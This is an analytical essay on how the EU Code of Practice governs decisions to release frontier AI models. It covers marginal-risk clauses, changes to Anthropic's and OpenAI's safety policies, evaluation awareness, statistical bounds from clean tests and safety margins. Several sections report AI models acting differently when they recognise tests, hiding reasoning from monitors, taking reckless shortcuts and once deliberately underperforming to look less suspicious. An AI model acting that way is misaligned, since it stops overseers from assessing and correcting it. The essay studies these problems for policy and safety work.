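Under a marginal-risk clause, a company counts only the risk that its model adds to a baseline, such as the models already on the market. A related clause lets a company relax its safeguards once a rival has released a comparable model without them. Under either clause, a company might accept a model that it would have rejected if it had no competitors.

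Anthropic's policy defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its own systems pose relatively less risk after allowing for "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic finds that systems like its own impose a high level of risk across the industry, and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, it must explain how its models and mitigations compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it sees in continuing, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern Anthropic, must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total risk.

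Comparing a model with others makes sense for some risks. METR's template, which follows the Code on this point, requires strong protection against theft unless a model is inferior to one that anyone can already download. A thief gains little by stealing a weaker model. The same reasoning can apply to misuse. If a public model already gives an attacker certain help, a second model with the same abilities may not make an attack much more likely.

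This reasoning works less well for loss of control. A misaligned model at one company adds to the risk from a misaligned model at another rather than replacing it, because each has its own access, overseers and opportunities for sabotage.

In a hypothetical example of criteria that depend on rivals, companies A, B and C each have one model. Each company initially accepts at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that its model escapes control and causes a catastrophe. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one model does this is at most about 0.3 percent a year. Each company also has a clause that allows it to accept as much risk as the riskiest comparable model on the market poses.

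Company A overestimates its safeguards and releases a model whose true risk is 1 in 200. Company B studies the model, works out the true figure and drops an expensive monitoring system, which raises its own risk to 1 in 200. Company C does the same. The combined risk is now about 1.5 percent a year, five times what it was.

Company A then discovers its mistake. Under its original limit, it would have to withdraw the model or improve its safeguards. But its rivals' models now also carry a risk of 1 in 200, so its criteria don't require it to do either. The acceptance step should have caught the error, but the error had changed the standard used in that step.

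The result is worse if each new model may be slightly riskier than the last. Suppose the companies accept any model that is no more than 20 percent riskier than the riskiest one already available. If the accepted risk started at 0.5 percent a year, it would pass 5 percent a year after 13 releases, although no single release would look like a large change.

Such a clause ties a provider's criteria to current practice, even though the acceptance step is supposed to judge that practice. It also makes the word "unavoidably" ambiguous. Company C can't remove the risk from A and B, so that risk is unavoidable for C. The same is true for A and B, but the three companies together could return to the original level of risk.

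### Why Anthropic no longer promises to stop alone

Anthropic's earlier policies did not depend on competitors in this way. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the first version committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before its models reached the next level.

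Anthropic abandoned the unconditional commitment in February 2026, reasoning that the total risk depends on all developers. It argued that if one company paused while others with weaker protections continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

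Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives further reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great and safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that safe development is possible. He also argues that a leading company can pull the others towards better practices because they compete for the same employees and customers, though he acknowledges that leading the field also speeds it up.

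This argument for continuing depends on the world being safer with Anthropic at the frontier, even if its model adds a good deal of risk, whereas the argument about stolen or misused models depends on the model adding little. That could be true, but it is very hard to test, and a rival that also considers itself the careful one could make the same argument. The acceptance decision would then depend as much on a company's view of its competitors as on anything it had learned about its model.

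The present policy still commits Anthropic to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve what it calls highly capable models, meaning models that cross the automated-research threshold:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
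- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument for safety, it will delay as needed until it at least matches their overall reduction of risk.

Neither situation seems likely to arise often. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wrote in November that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". With a gap that small, Anthropic would rarely have clear evidence that no competitor was close behind. The other commitment fails if even one competitor is careless or doesn't show its evidence.

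Outside these situations, the policy says only that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Anthropic no longer promises to stop whenever its mitigations are inadequate. In April 2026, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and in November it announced a voluntary delay of at least six weeks in training its next model.

A provider would have difficulty using Anthropic's marginal-risk clause as an acceptance criterion under the Code. Measure 4.1 requires the provider to justify how its criteria ensure that the risk is acceptable. The clause is for cases where the industry-wide risk is high, and the fact that competitors' models are just as dangerous does not show that the risk is acceptable.

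### How companies revise their criteria

METR's template shows how a provider might apply Measure 1.3, the Code's rule on updating Frameworks. The provider would reassess its Framework at least once a year, or sooner if a material change could make it inadequate, and would keep a changelog.

Stelling and colleagues found that commitments in some frameworks had become weaker or less specific without clear justification. They point out that without a changelog, outsiders can't easily tell a reasonable correction from a lowered standard.

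Anthropic's policy includes a detailed changelog, which records changes in both directions.

| Date | What Anthropic changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The ability to replicate and adapt autonomously triggers further evaluation, no longer stronger safeguards automatically | Looser |
| October 2024 | New threshold for models that can significantly advance AI research | Stricter |
| March 2025 | Drops a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level in advance | Looser |
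| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers any sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| February 2026 | Separates its own plans from recommendations to the industry; introduces regular Risk Reports | Looser on stopping, stricter on disclosure |
| April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review of Risk Reports | Stricter |
| July 2026 | Automated-research threshold excludes cases where overall progress is steady or slowing | Narrower |

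Some of the looser rules may well be better. Anthropic, for example, made the first change because, it said, it no longer believed that the level of replication ability it had originally considered called for the stronger safeguards. The March 2025 change fits less well with the Code. Anthropic decided that planning one level ahead added unnecessary complexity, but four months later the Code required providers to define at least one tier that their models had not reached.

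Anthropic changed its thresholds for AI research as its models were approaching them. Under the rules in force at the start of 2026, if a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that identified the main misalignment risks and explained how it had mitigated them. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

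Two weeks later, the rewritten policy replaced that system. The lower threshold had concerned the full automation of entry-level AI research. The current one is higher and requires either models that could replace the entire research staff or a doubling of progress. Anthropic still scrutinizes less capable models. It had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, even though it had found that the model did not cross the threshold, and the separate misalignment threshold covers models well short of full automation. The consequences of crossing a threshold changed more, since Anthropic's strongest demands are now recommendations.

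The July 2026 revision changed what counts as a doubling of progress. If progress would have slowed to threefold growth a year without AI tools, and the tools keep it at the usual ninefold, then by Anthropic's measure AI has doubled the rate of progress, because growing ninefold means growing threefold twice. Under the revised definition, this does not count, because overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic argued that the threshold should identify the start of runaway self-improvement, whereas steady progress may continue at the same pace. This is plausible, but the revision also made the threshold harder to reach when Anthropic was close to it.

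Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below the threshold of a factor of two. METR, which reviewed an unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the revised definition took effect, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned against that conclusion. The acceleration is so hard to measure that a difference of 0.03 should not carry much weight.

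After the revision, Anthropic did not stay below the threshold for long. On 10 November it stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. Including expected doublings makes the threshold stricter, since measurements of progress lag behind the research that produced it, but it also makes the finding hard for outsiders to check. According to Zinner, Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, and its redactions prevented METR from passing on some of the forecasts.

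The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the April 2025 version did not yet specify how the company would respond to Critical capabilities. In August 2026, OpenAI found that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it began rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold and set out stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI had set the threshold beforehand, but it was still deciding how to respond when it had a finished product to protect.

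## Estimating the risk when alignment cannot be verified

To find out whether its model meets the criteria it has set for loss of control, a provider must estimate how likely people are to lose control of the model and how much harm would follow. Much of the evidence comes from tests, and the model may recognise that it is being tested.

### The estimate and the tests behind it

Measure 3.4 of the Code requires the provider to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, using at least state-of-the-art methods. The estimate doesn't have to contain a number. Samwald and colleagues give examples that vary from a single word, such as "moderate" or "critical", to a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros.

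A risk score given in words is hard to check. If a provider calls the probability of a catastrophe "very low", one reader may think of 1 in 1,000 and another of 1 in a million. Such scores are also hard to combine, which matters because the provider has to judge its model's overall systemic risk as well as each risk separately. But nobody has a proven way to calculate the probability of loss of control, and a figure such as 0.4 percent would suggest a precision that no provider has. A provider could avoid both vagueness and false precision by giving a wide range or by defining its words in numbers.

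Among other conditions, Appendix 3 requires the tests behind the estimate to have external validity, meaning that the results can serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". The provider may show this by documenting how varied its test environment is and how it differs from the real world. This is weak proof, because a provider can describe a difference accurately without knowing whether it matters. If a model behaves well only because it recognises the test, even good documentation does not make the results a proxy for its behaviour elsewhere.

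Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do or tends to do. Testers can underestimate a model because they gave it poor tools or instructions, or because it deliberately performed below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. The provider must minimise both risks, for example by giving the model more computing time or training it further on the task. Its testers must also be at least as skilled as the people who might misuse the model, and must give the model at least the tools and software it will have in normal use. Matching the skill of potential misusers is a useful benchmark for biological or cyber risks, but when the danger is the model's own behaviour, there may be no misuser to match, so the provider has only expected use as a benchmark.

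### Three ways to argue that the risk is acceptable

A misaligned model causes harm only if it attempts something harmful and succeeds. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) bases its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company gave to a limited group of customers in April, on this distinction. A provider can argue that its model is not inclined to attempt harm, that it lacks the ability to succeed, or that safeguards would stop it.

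| Argument | What the provider has to show | Does it require verified alignment? | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of capability | The model could not cause a loss of control even if it tried | No, but the tests must expose a model that hides its abilities | More capable models |
| Containment | Safeguards work against a model that tries to defeat them | No, since the provider can assume the worst about the model | More capable models, and harm that nobody can reverse |
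| Lack of inclination | The model's good behaviour in tests carries over to real use | Yes | Evaluation awareness |

The simplest argument that a model poses little risk is that it lacks the capability to cause serious harm. This argument suits the Code, whose risk tiers start from what a model can do. A model that loses track of a task after ten minutes will not take over a data centre, whatever its goals. But the argument weakens with each generation of models, because providers are trying to sell abilities that the Code lists as capabilities that can give rise to systemic risk, including working autonomously, planning far ahead, using tools and automating AI research. The Code also applies only to the most advanced models, so the providers it covers will be the first that can no longer rely on this argument.

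By April, the argument had already weakened for Mythos Preview. Anthropic used the model widely for its own research and engineering, and wrote that it could not rely on the model's limited access to rule out any of the six routes to harm it examined. The company still considered the model poor at acting covertly. On one test of whether a model can complete a hidden second task unnoticed, its success rate in runs with long written reasoning was about 3.8 percent, up from about zero for earlier models. That rate is still low, but Anthropic could not rule out that the model had held back. In a separate test, the model once deliberately submitted a weaker result to look less suspicious. Further training is one of the elicitation methods in Appendix 3.2, but Anthropic did not train the model on the hidden-task tests because it expected the obvious ways of doing so to exaggerate the model's ability.

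Containment is more promising for a provider that cannot verify alignment. Its staff can act as a misaligned model, attack their own safeguards and count how often they get through. Appendix 3.3 requires these tests to be more thorough the more the acceptance determination depends on the safeguards. However, the attackers in the tests may be less capable than the model. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) adds that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful techniques could degrade as AI develops. Monitoring that reviews a model's actions afterwards also can't undo irreversible harm.

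Anthropic combines all three arguments. For each of the six routes to harm, it rated every argument that Mythos Preview was safe as "weak" or "moderate". Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason.

Some of Anthropic's arguments could fail together. In its alignment tests, the model took reckless shortcuts to complete assigned tasks but showed no sign of hidden harmful goals. Anthropic considered three explanations for the absence of such signs: the model had no such goals, it had them and concealed them, or the tests had not triggered them. Anthropic thought concealment unlikely because the model was not good enough at keeping secrets. The argument about inclination therefore depends on the argument about capability. If a later model is better at keeping secrets, the same clean results will be weaker evidence about its goals.

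The August risk report has a similar structure. Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also argues that safeguards are "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in particular contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to do so when misalignment is pervasive and unknown. Its safety argument for this worst kind of misalignment therefore depends heavily on the claim that the models don't have it, which nobody can verify.

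### What a long run of clean tests can prove

Suppose a provider runs 10,000 independent tests and the model behaves well in all of them. This result limits how often the model is likely to misbehave, but does not prove that it never will. If the model misbehaves in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, which for 10,000 tests is 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were higher, the provider would have had at least a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure.

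If the model recognises a share *q* of the tests and always behaves well in those, each test exposes a failure with probability (1 − *q*)*p* instead of *p*, so the upper bound on *p* becomes 3/((1 − *q*)*n*). This bounds the probability of failure when the model does not think it is being tested.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Tests that are informative, out of 10,000 | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million real tasks |
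|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 0.0003 | 300 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.0006 | 600 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 0.003 | 3,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 0.03 | 30,000 |
| 100% | 0 | None | Any number |

In every row, the provider sees 10,000 tests without a failure. The provider can compensate for some recognition by running more tests. If the model recognises 90 percent of tests, 100,000 tests without a failure bring the bound back to 0.0003. If the model recognises every test, running more will not lower the bound.

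The calculation also depends on assumptions that a real provider may not be able to meet:

- **The tests are independent.** If the 10,000 tests are minor variations on 100 scenarios, and the model always acts the same way within a scenario, the provider really has 100 tests. The bound is then 0.03 even if the model recognises none of them.
- **The unrecognised tests resemble real use.** A staged chance to seize control of a company's servers may be easier to recognise than a routine coding task. The informative tests would then be mostly dull ones.
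- **The failure rate stays the same.** New tools or a new kind of customer could raise it after release.
- **The graders catch every failure.** If they catch only half, the bound doubles.
- **The provider knows *q*.** A provider that can say only that *q* is somewhere between 50 and 99 percent has a bound somewhere between 0.0006 and 0.03, a fifty-fold difference.

The bound gives every failure equal weight, which is suitable when each one causes limited damage. But a single failure might be enough for loss of control, if the model had behaved safely until an opportunity arose.

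### How often models recognise tests

Developers have begun to measure something close to *q*. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity during a series of alignment tests. In 43 percent of the transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were 36, 35 and 32 percent, as quoted from Anthropic's documentation in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

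With *q* at 0.43, the bound for 10,000 clean tests would be about 0.0005, which hardly differs from the bound for a model that recognises nothing. But the 43 percent is not a measurement of *q*, which could be higher or lower. The figure leaves out any awareness that the tools missed. It also includes choices that awareness may have changed for the worse or in some harmless way, as well as those in which the model behaved well *because* it recognised the test. The main complaint from cheema is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction. A provider would need that estimate to know how far to discount its clean results.

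Testers used to look for a model's awareness of being tested mainly in its written reasoning, but this catches only part of it. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant evaluation awareness and did not always put it into words. The same month, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, mentioned such awareness significantly more often than its predecessors had. For a set of case studies on its research blog, Anthropic picked transcripts in which the model never mentioned a test, but cautioned that this was far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness.

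For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried two main ways round this problem. One was to study how the model behaved in the company's day-to-day work, where there is no test to recognise. This is probably the best evidence available, since *q* is close to zero. But real work rarely presents the extreme or unusual situations that testers can stage, so a provider has trouble getting many situations that are both realistic and likely to prompt misbehaviour.

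The other way was to suppress the internal activity associated with recognising a test and repeat the tests. Some misbehaviour, particularly going along with harmful instructions, became modestly more common, while deception and power-seeking changed little. This is mildly reassuring about the most dangerous tendencies, but Anthropic had no direct evidence that the technique would reliably expose a model that behaved well only in tests. It still concluded, mainly from the evidence from real work, that evaluation awareness was unlikely to have undermined its assessment.

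By April, Anthropic had also run four exercises to check its tests against model organisms, which are deliberately misaligned models. Its testing methods identified the misaligned models in three exercises, although in one of those three the automated test caught only 7 of 10 planted behaviours. In the most recent exercise, the full alignment audit missed the misaligned model, which misbehaved only under conditions that the audit did not reproduce. Anthropic's monitoring did detect the behaviour. The three successful exercises used older and weaker models than Mythos Preview, so they provide less evidence about whether the audit would catch a misaligned model of its strength. Four exercises are also far too few to show that the tests catch 9 in 10 misaligned models, as the strict criteria described earlier require.

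### What researchers can learn from inside the model

If researchers could read a model's goals directly, evaluation awareness would matter much less. This is one of the hopes behind interpretability, the study of the internal workings of AI models. A complete reading would let the provider verify whether the model was aligned.

Interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have moved away from trying to understand fully how their models work. Anthropic's team had long pursued this aim by breaking its models down into parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explains that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models for misalignment that they don't put into words. Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems a year earlier, as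 *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains.

Anthropic made this change partly because the older methods may be becoming less effective. Overseers have relied on reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, which works only if the model does its important thinking in writing. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Tools that inspect a model's internal activity could reveal reasoning that the model does not write out, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

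If interpretability tools found a clear internal sign of deception, that would be good evidence that a model is misaligned, but finding no sign is weak evidence that it is aligned, since the tools may have missed it. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment but adds that "failure to do so tells us little". In an acceptance determination, interpretability can therefore give a provider a reason to reject a model more easily than a reason to accept one.

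### The safety margin

The provider may not simply compare its best estimate with its criteria. Measure 4.1 requires it to build in a safety margin that is appropriate for the risk and takes account of possible limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

- the sources of the risk, for example if the model becomes more capable after the assessment;
- the assessment itself, for example if testers failed to draw out the model's full abilities, or if similar assessments have proved inaccurate in the past;
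- the safety and security mitigations, for example if someone or something circumvents, deactivates or subverts them.

A model that may recognise its tests raises doubts in all three areas. It may gain new tools after release, its clean results may be misleading, and it may be able to get round its monitoring. The Code does not fix the size of the margin, but Measure 7.2 requires the provider to give details of it in the Model Report, where the provider justifies its decision to the AI Office. The provider must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. If the justification rests on the model's lack of capability, an obvious condition would be that the model is better at concealment than the tests showed.

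A provider can apply a margin by using the upper end of a numerical estimate's range or by raising a verbal score one step, for instance from "very low" to "low". Anthropic did something like the second in 2026, although under its own policy rather than in a published determination under the Code. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, the company again chose "very low" for Mythos Preview but said the risk was higher than for earlier models. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" and attributed the change to increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. According to a news report carried by the trading platform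 Webull, Anthropic thought its existing arguments would probably still support "very low" but chose the more cautious rating.

Here Anthropic counted its own uncertainty against its models by giving them a higher risk score. But a higher score changes a decision only if it crosses a threshold, and Anthropic had not said that "low" risk was unacceptable. Under the Code, a safety margin likewise has no effect unless the provider's criteria state which scores are unacceptable.

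### Whether ignorance counts against the model

Providers could interpret the safety margin in two opposite ways. On a cautious reading, the margin must be wider the less a provider knows about its model, so a model whose alignment nobody can verify fails the acceptance criteria. On a permissive reading, a provider that has searched properly for problems and found none may conclude that the risk is low.

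The two readings give different results for the example of 10,000 clean tests if the provider's limit is a failure rate of 0.001. On the permissive reading, the bound is 0.0003 and the model passes. On the cautious reading, the provider has to allow for tests that the model may have recognised. The model then passes only if the provider can show that this share is at most 70 percent, where the bound reaches 0.001. If the provider can't rule out that the model recognised 90 percent of the tests, it needs 30,000 clean tests, and if it can't rule out 99 percent, it needs 300,000. If it can't rule out 100 percent, no number of these tests is enough, and it has to base its case on the model's lack of capability or on its safeguards instead.

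The Code mostly supports the cautious reading. The margin must reflect the "limitations" of the assessment, and a test that the model can recognise is clearly limited. Two other passages treat missing information as a reason for caution. Under Appendix 3.5, a provider that has searched for qualified outside evaluators but failed to appoint any must account for the resulting uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Under Appendix 2.2, a provider can skip parts of the process for a model that is at least as safe as an earlier one, but if it lacks information about the earlier model, it must use a "sufficiently wide safety margin" in the comparison.

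These passages do not fully support the cautious reading. Appendix 2.2 governs a shortcut, where it makes sense to be strict, and its phrase does not reappear in Measure 4.1. Under Measure 4.1, the margin must be "appropriate" and must "take into account" uncertainty, and a provider could claim that a very small margin does so. Nothing in the Code states that the margin must keep growing until the model fails.

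The permissive reading also has some support in the text. Appendix 2.1 describes which models can serve as the safe point of comparison for that shortcut. A model that was on the market before the Code came out can qualify without having gone through an acceptance determination, provided that the provider has enough information about it and no "reasonable grounds to believe" that its risks are unacceptable. This test does rely on a lack of evidence against the model, but it was written for older models. For new ones, the Code requires a positive finding that the risk is acceptable.

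The permissive reading is also partly right that finding nothing is evidence that there is nothing to find, but this holds only to the extent that the search would have found a problem if there were one. In July, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as "very low", partly because the model showed "no new concerning alignment properties". Anthropic also judged that the model's observed ability to act covertly gave the company no reason to be less confident than before. Accepting the rating depends on accepting that judgement.

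The most defensible interpretation is that clean test results should lower the risk estimate only to the extent that the provider can show its tests would have detected misalignment, and that the safety margin has to cover the remaining uncertainty. This would stop a provider from counting 10,000 tests as 10,000 pieces of evidence when the model could recognise them as tests. A model with unverified alignment could still pass if it was too weak to cause the harm in question, as could a more capable model if its safeguards held up against a determined attack.

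Recital (g), on the precautionary principle, could justify even more caution. The principle generally means that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying action against serious harm. The risk from a model whose alignment nobody can verify fits the recital's description of risks that science cannot yet fully assess. But the only consequence the recital states explicitly concerns identifying risks, which adds very little for loss of control, because every signatory has to assess that risk anyway.

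A supporter of the cautious reading could argue that the principle must therefore have some effect elsewhere, or it would be almost irrelevant to one of the risks it fits best. Recital (i) strengthens this argument because it requires signatories to interpret the Code in light of its purpose. But the drafters spelled out one consequence of the principle and could easily have added another for the acceptance determination. Even if the supporter is right, precaution would only be a reason for a wider margin, and a provider would still have to decide how wide to make it.

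## When a provider may proceed and when it must stop

After comparing a model's risks with its criteria, the provider has to act on the result. Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a signatory "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must first make sure that they are acceptable and will remain so. Samwald and colleagues list three things the provider must then do:

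- keep the model off the market, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary";
- add safety or security mitigations;
- repeat the risk identification, the risk analysis and the acceptance determination.

The same duties apply if the provider can reasonably foresee that it will soon be unable to find the risks acceptable, for example because it is about to give the model new tools.

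The criteria also apply after release. If something such as a serious incident materially undermines the provider's reasons for accepting the model, the provider must repeat the full assessment. Uuk reports that when the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents in November 2026, it asked how they had changed their risk assessments in response. A provider can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded. Controlling the risks of a downloadable model therefore depends almost entirely on the decision before release.

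### The case that refusal is the default

The word "only" means that a provider must find the risk acceptable before it may proceed, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. If an open question about alignment leaves the provider unable to tell whether the risk is acceptable, it may not release the model.

Before proceeding, a provider must find each identified risk acceptable, as well as the overall risk, so good results on biological and cyber risks can't make up for uncertainty about loss of control. Adding mitigations isn't enough to let the provider proceed, because it must then assess the model again. If it has tried every available mitigation and is still unsure whether the risks are acceptable, it must continue to wait.

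The European Commission's third draft was weaker on this point, since the comparison with the criteria merely had to "inform the decision". Under that wording alone, a provider could have found the risk too high and released the model anyway because it expected large benefits, although other commitments in the draft required providers to reduce risks to acceptable levels. The drafters later replaced "inform" with "only", most likely because they wanted the finding to be binding.

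The opening text of Commitment 4 still contains some softer wording. Signatories commit to deciding whether to proceed "based on" the acceptance determination, which could mean giving it weight without being bound by it. However, Measure 4.2 specifies how they must carry out that commitment, and its wording rules out that reading.

The default still depends on the provider's criteria, since lenient ones allow a positive finding without verified alignment.

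### Why refusal may be rare

Under Measure 4.2, a provider may proceed if it finds the risks acceptable. Any other result sends it back to the start of the process, so a refusal is never final. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) describes a cycle in which companies add mitigations and repeat the assessment until the risks reach acceptable levels. The Code sets no maximum number of rounds and no waiting period between them. It also lets the provider judge every round itself, although its commercial reasons to release the model may grow with each delay.

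A model can pass by luck if its provider repeats the assessment. The strict criteria described earlier require alignment tests that catch at least 9 in 10 misaligned models. If a provider checks its tests on 20 deliberately misaligned models, the tests must catch at least 18. Tests that catch only 8 in 10 on average would still pass this check about 21 percent of the time. If the provider trains 20 new misaligned models for each check and changes nothing else, its chance of passing at least once is 37 percent after two checks and 60 percent after four.

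The provider could avoid this error by combining the results. Over four rounds, the tests would catch about 64 of 80 misaligned models, well short of the 72 required. The Code doesn't explicitly require providers to combine rounds, but the determination must take account of the information gathered in the risk analysis, and the safety margin must allow for the accuracy of similar past assessments. A provider would therefore struggle to justify counting only the one round that went well.

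Mitigations can make a later pass less informative. If the provider trains a model not to repeat the bad behaviour that the tests found, the model may behave better in general, or it may only learn to avoid what the tests detect. Samwald and colleagues recognise this problem. The Code requires providers to report the limitations of their mitigations, and gives the example that training on undesirable behaviour can make future instances harder to identify.

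The provider may also restrict a release instead of cancelling it. Measure 5.1 lists staged access as a safety mitigation. For example, a provider could start with vetted users and admit more people as evidence comes in. Selling a model to a few trusted customers still makes it available on the market, so the provider must first find the risks acceptable. But a restricted release may pose less risk than a general one, so the provider could find the restricted release acceptable even if it would not accept a general one.

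Vetting customers could be a good reason to accept a model's misuse risk, since vetted customers are less likely to attack anyone. It does much less to prevent loss of control, because a misaligned model is still misaligned when a trustworthy bank uses it, and the bank may give it access to more valuable systems than an ordinary user would. Limiting the model's tools and permissions would address that risk more directly.

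### One model through two rounds

In a hypothetical case, a provider applies the same strict criteria, which rule out release in tier 3, to models that can complete tasks of more than 200 hours. A model could then be blocked from release.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest tasks the model completes | 60 hours | 230 hours |
| Result of the alignment tests | No sign of misalignment | No sign of misalignment |
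| Misaligned models the tests catch | 1 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Risk tier | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
| Finding | Not acceptable until the tests improve | Not acceptable |

After the first round, the provider withholds the model and spends two months developing better alignment tests. With these, the model would now pass at 60 hours. But the provider has also improved its tests of what the model can do. Given better tools and more computing time, the model completes much longer tasks than anyone had realised it could, which puts it in tier 3.

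Further alignment tests or monitoring can't make a tier 3 model acceptable, because under the provider's criteria no mitigation can. The provider can make the model less capable, rewrite its Framework or give up on the release. The Code did not require a tier that rules out release, so the model is permanently blocked from release only because the provider chose to write one.

Under the lenient criteria, the model would have passed in round 1. Even if the provider had later discovered the longer tasks, it could have kept selling the model with constant monitoring.

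Even if no tier rules out release, a model could be stuck indefinitely if nobody knew how to improve the tests. The delay alone might lead the provider to abandon it. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so four rounds of new tests would take about four months, plus the time spent on mitigations. If the leading companies are only a few months apart, as Amodei believes, the model could be out of date before it passed.

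### A shorter route for models similar to earlier ones

Appendix 2 of the Code lets a provider do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model. The provider compares the two models separately for each systemic risk, so a new model could qualify on biological risk but not on loss of control.

A model can be a reference model if its provider has completed the full assessment and found the risk acceptable, and the AI Office has received its Model Report. Models on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 are exempt from these requirements. The Code assumes that a provider knows enough about its own models to use them as references.

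Samwald and colleagues don't explain why they admitted the older models. One likely reason is that no model had completed the Code's assessment when the Code came out, so without the older models nobody could have used the route at first. The older models also had a record of real use, and a new model that is no more dangerous than one already on sale may add little risk. These reasons are weaker for loss of control, where a clean record is weaker evidence of safety and the risks from separate models add up.

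The new model must meet three conditions. The provider must foresee no materially different way in which the risk could arise. The model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible errors and minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. There must also be no known difference between the models, such as in their design or tendencies, that the provider could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially.

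The word "known" is a problem for a provider that cannot verify alignment, because two models with the same benchmark scores may have learned different goals without the provider knowing of any difference to report. A model that deliberately did badly on the benchmarks would look safer than its reference model. The Code requires providers to minimise such deception on these benchmarks too, but they may not succeed.

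A model that qualifies brings the provider several reliefs:

- It does not need independent outside evaluators to test the model for that risk before release.
- It does not have to give outside evaluators free access to the model for that risk after release.
- It can skip the six-monthly update of the Model Report if the model qualifies for every identified risk.
- It does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report.

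The provider must still determine whether the risks are acceptable, so this route does not allow it to release a model that it would otherwise have to withhold. But fewer outsiders will see the evidence behind its decision.

Small permitted increases in capability could add up. If each new model is 2 percent more capable than its reference model and becomes the reference for the next, the tenth new model will be 22 percent more capable than the original and the twentieth 49 percent. The Code appears to allow such a chain. A model that benefited from the reliefs can become a reference model once the provider has completed the assessment and submitted the Model Report. No rule requires a comparison with the first model in the chain.

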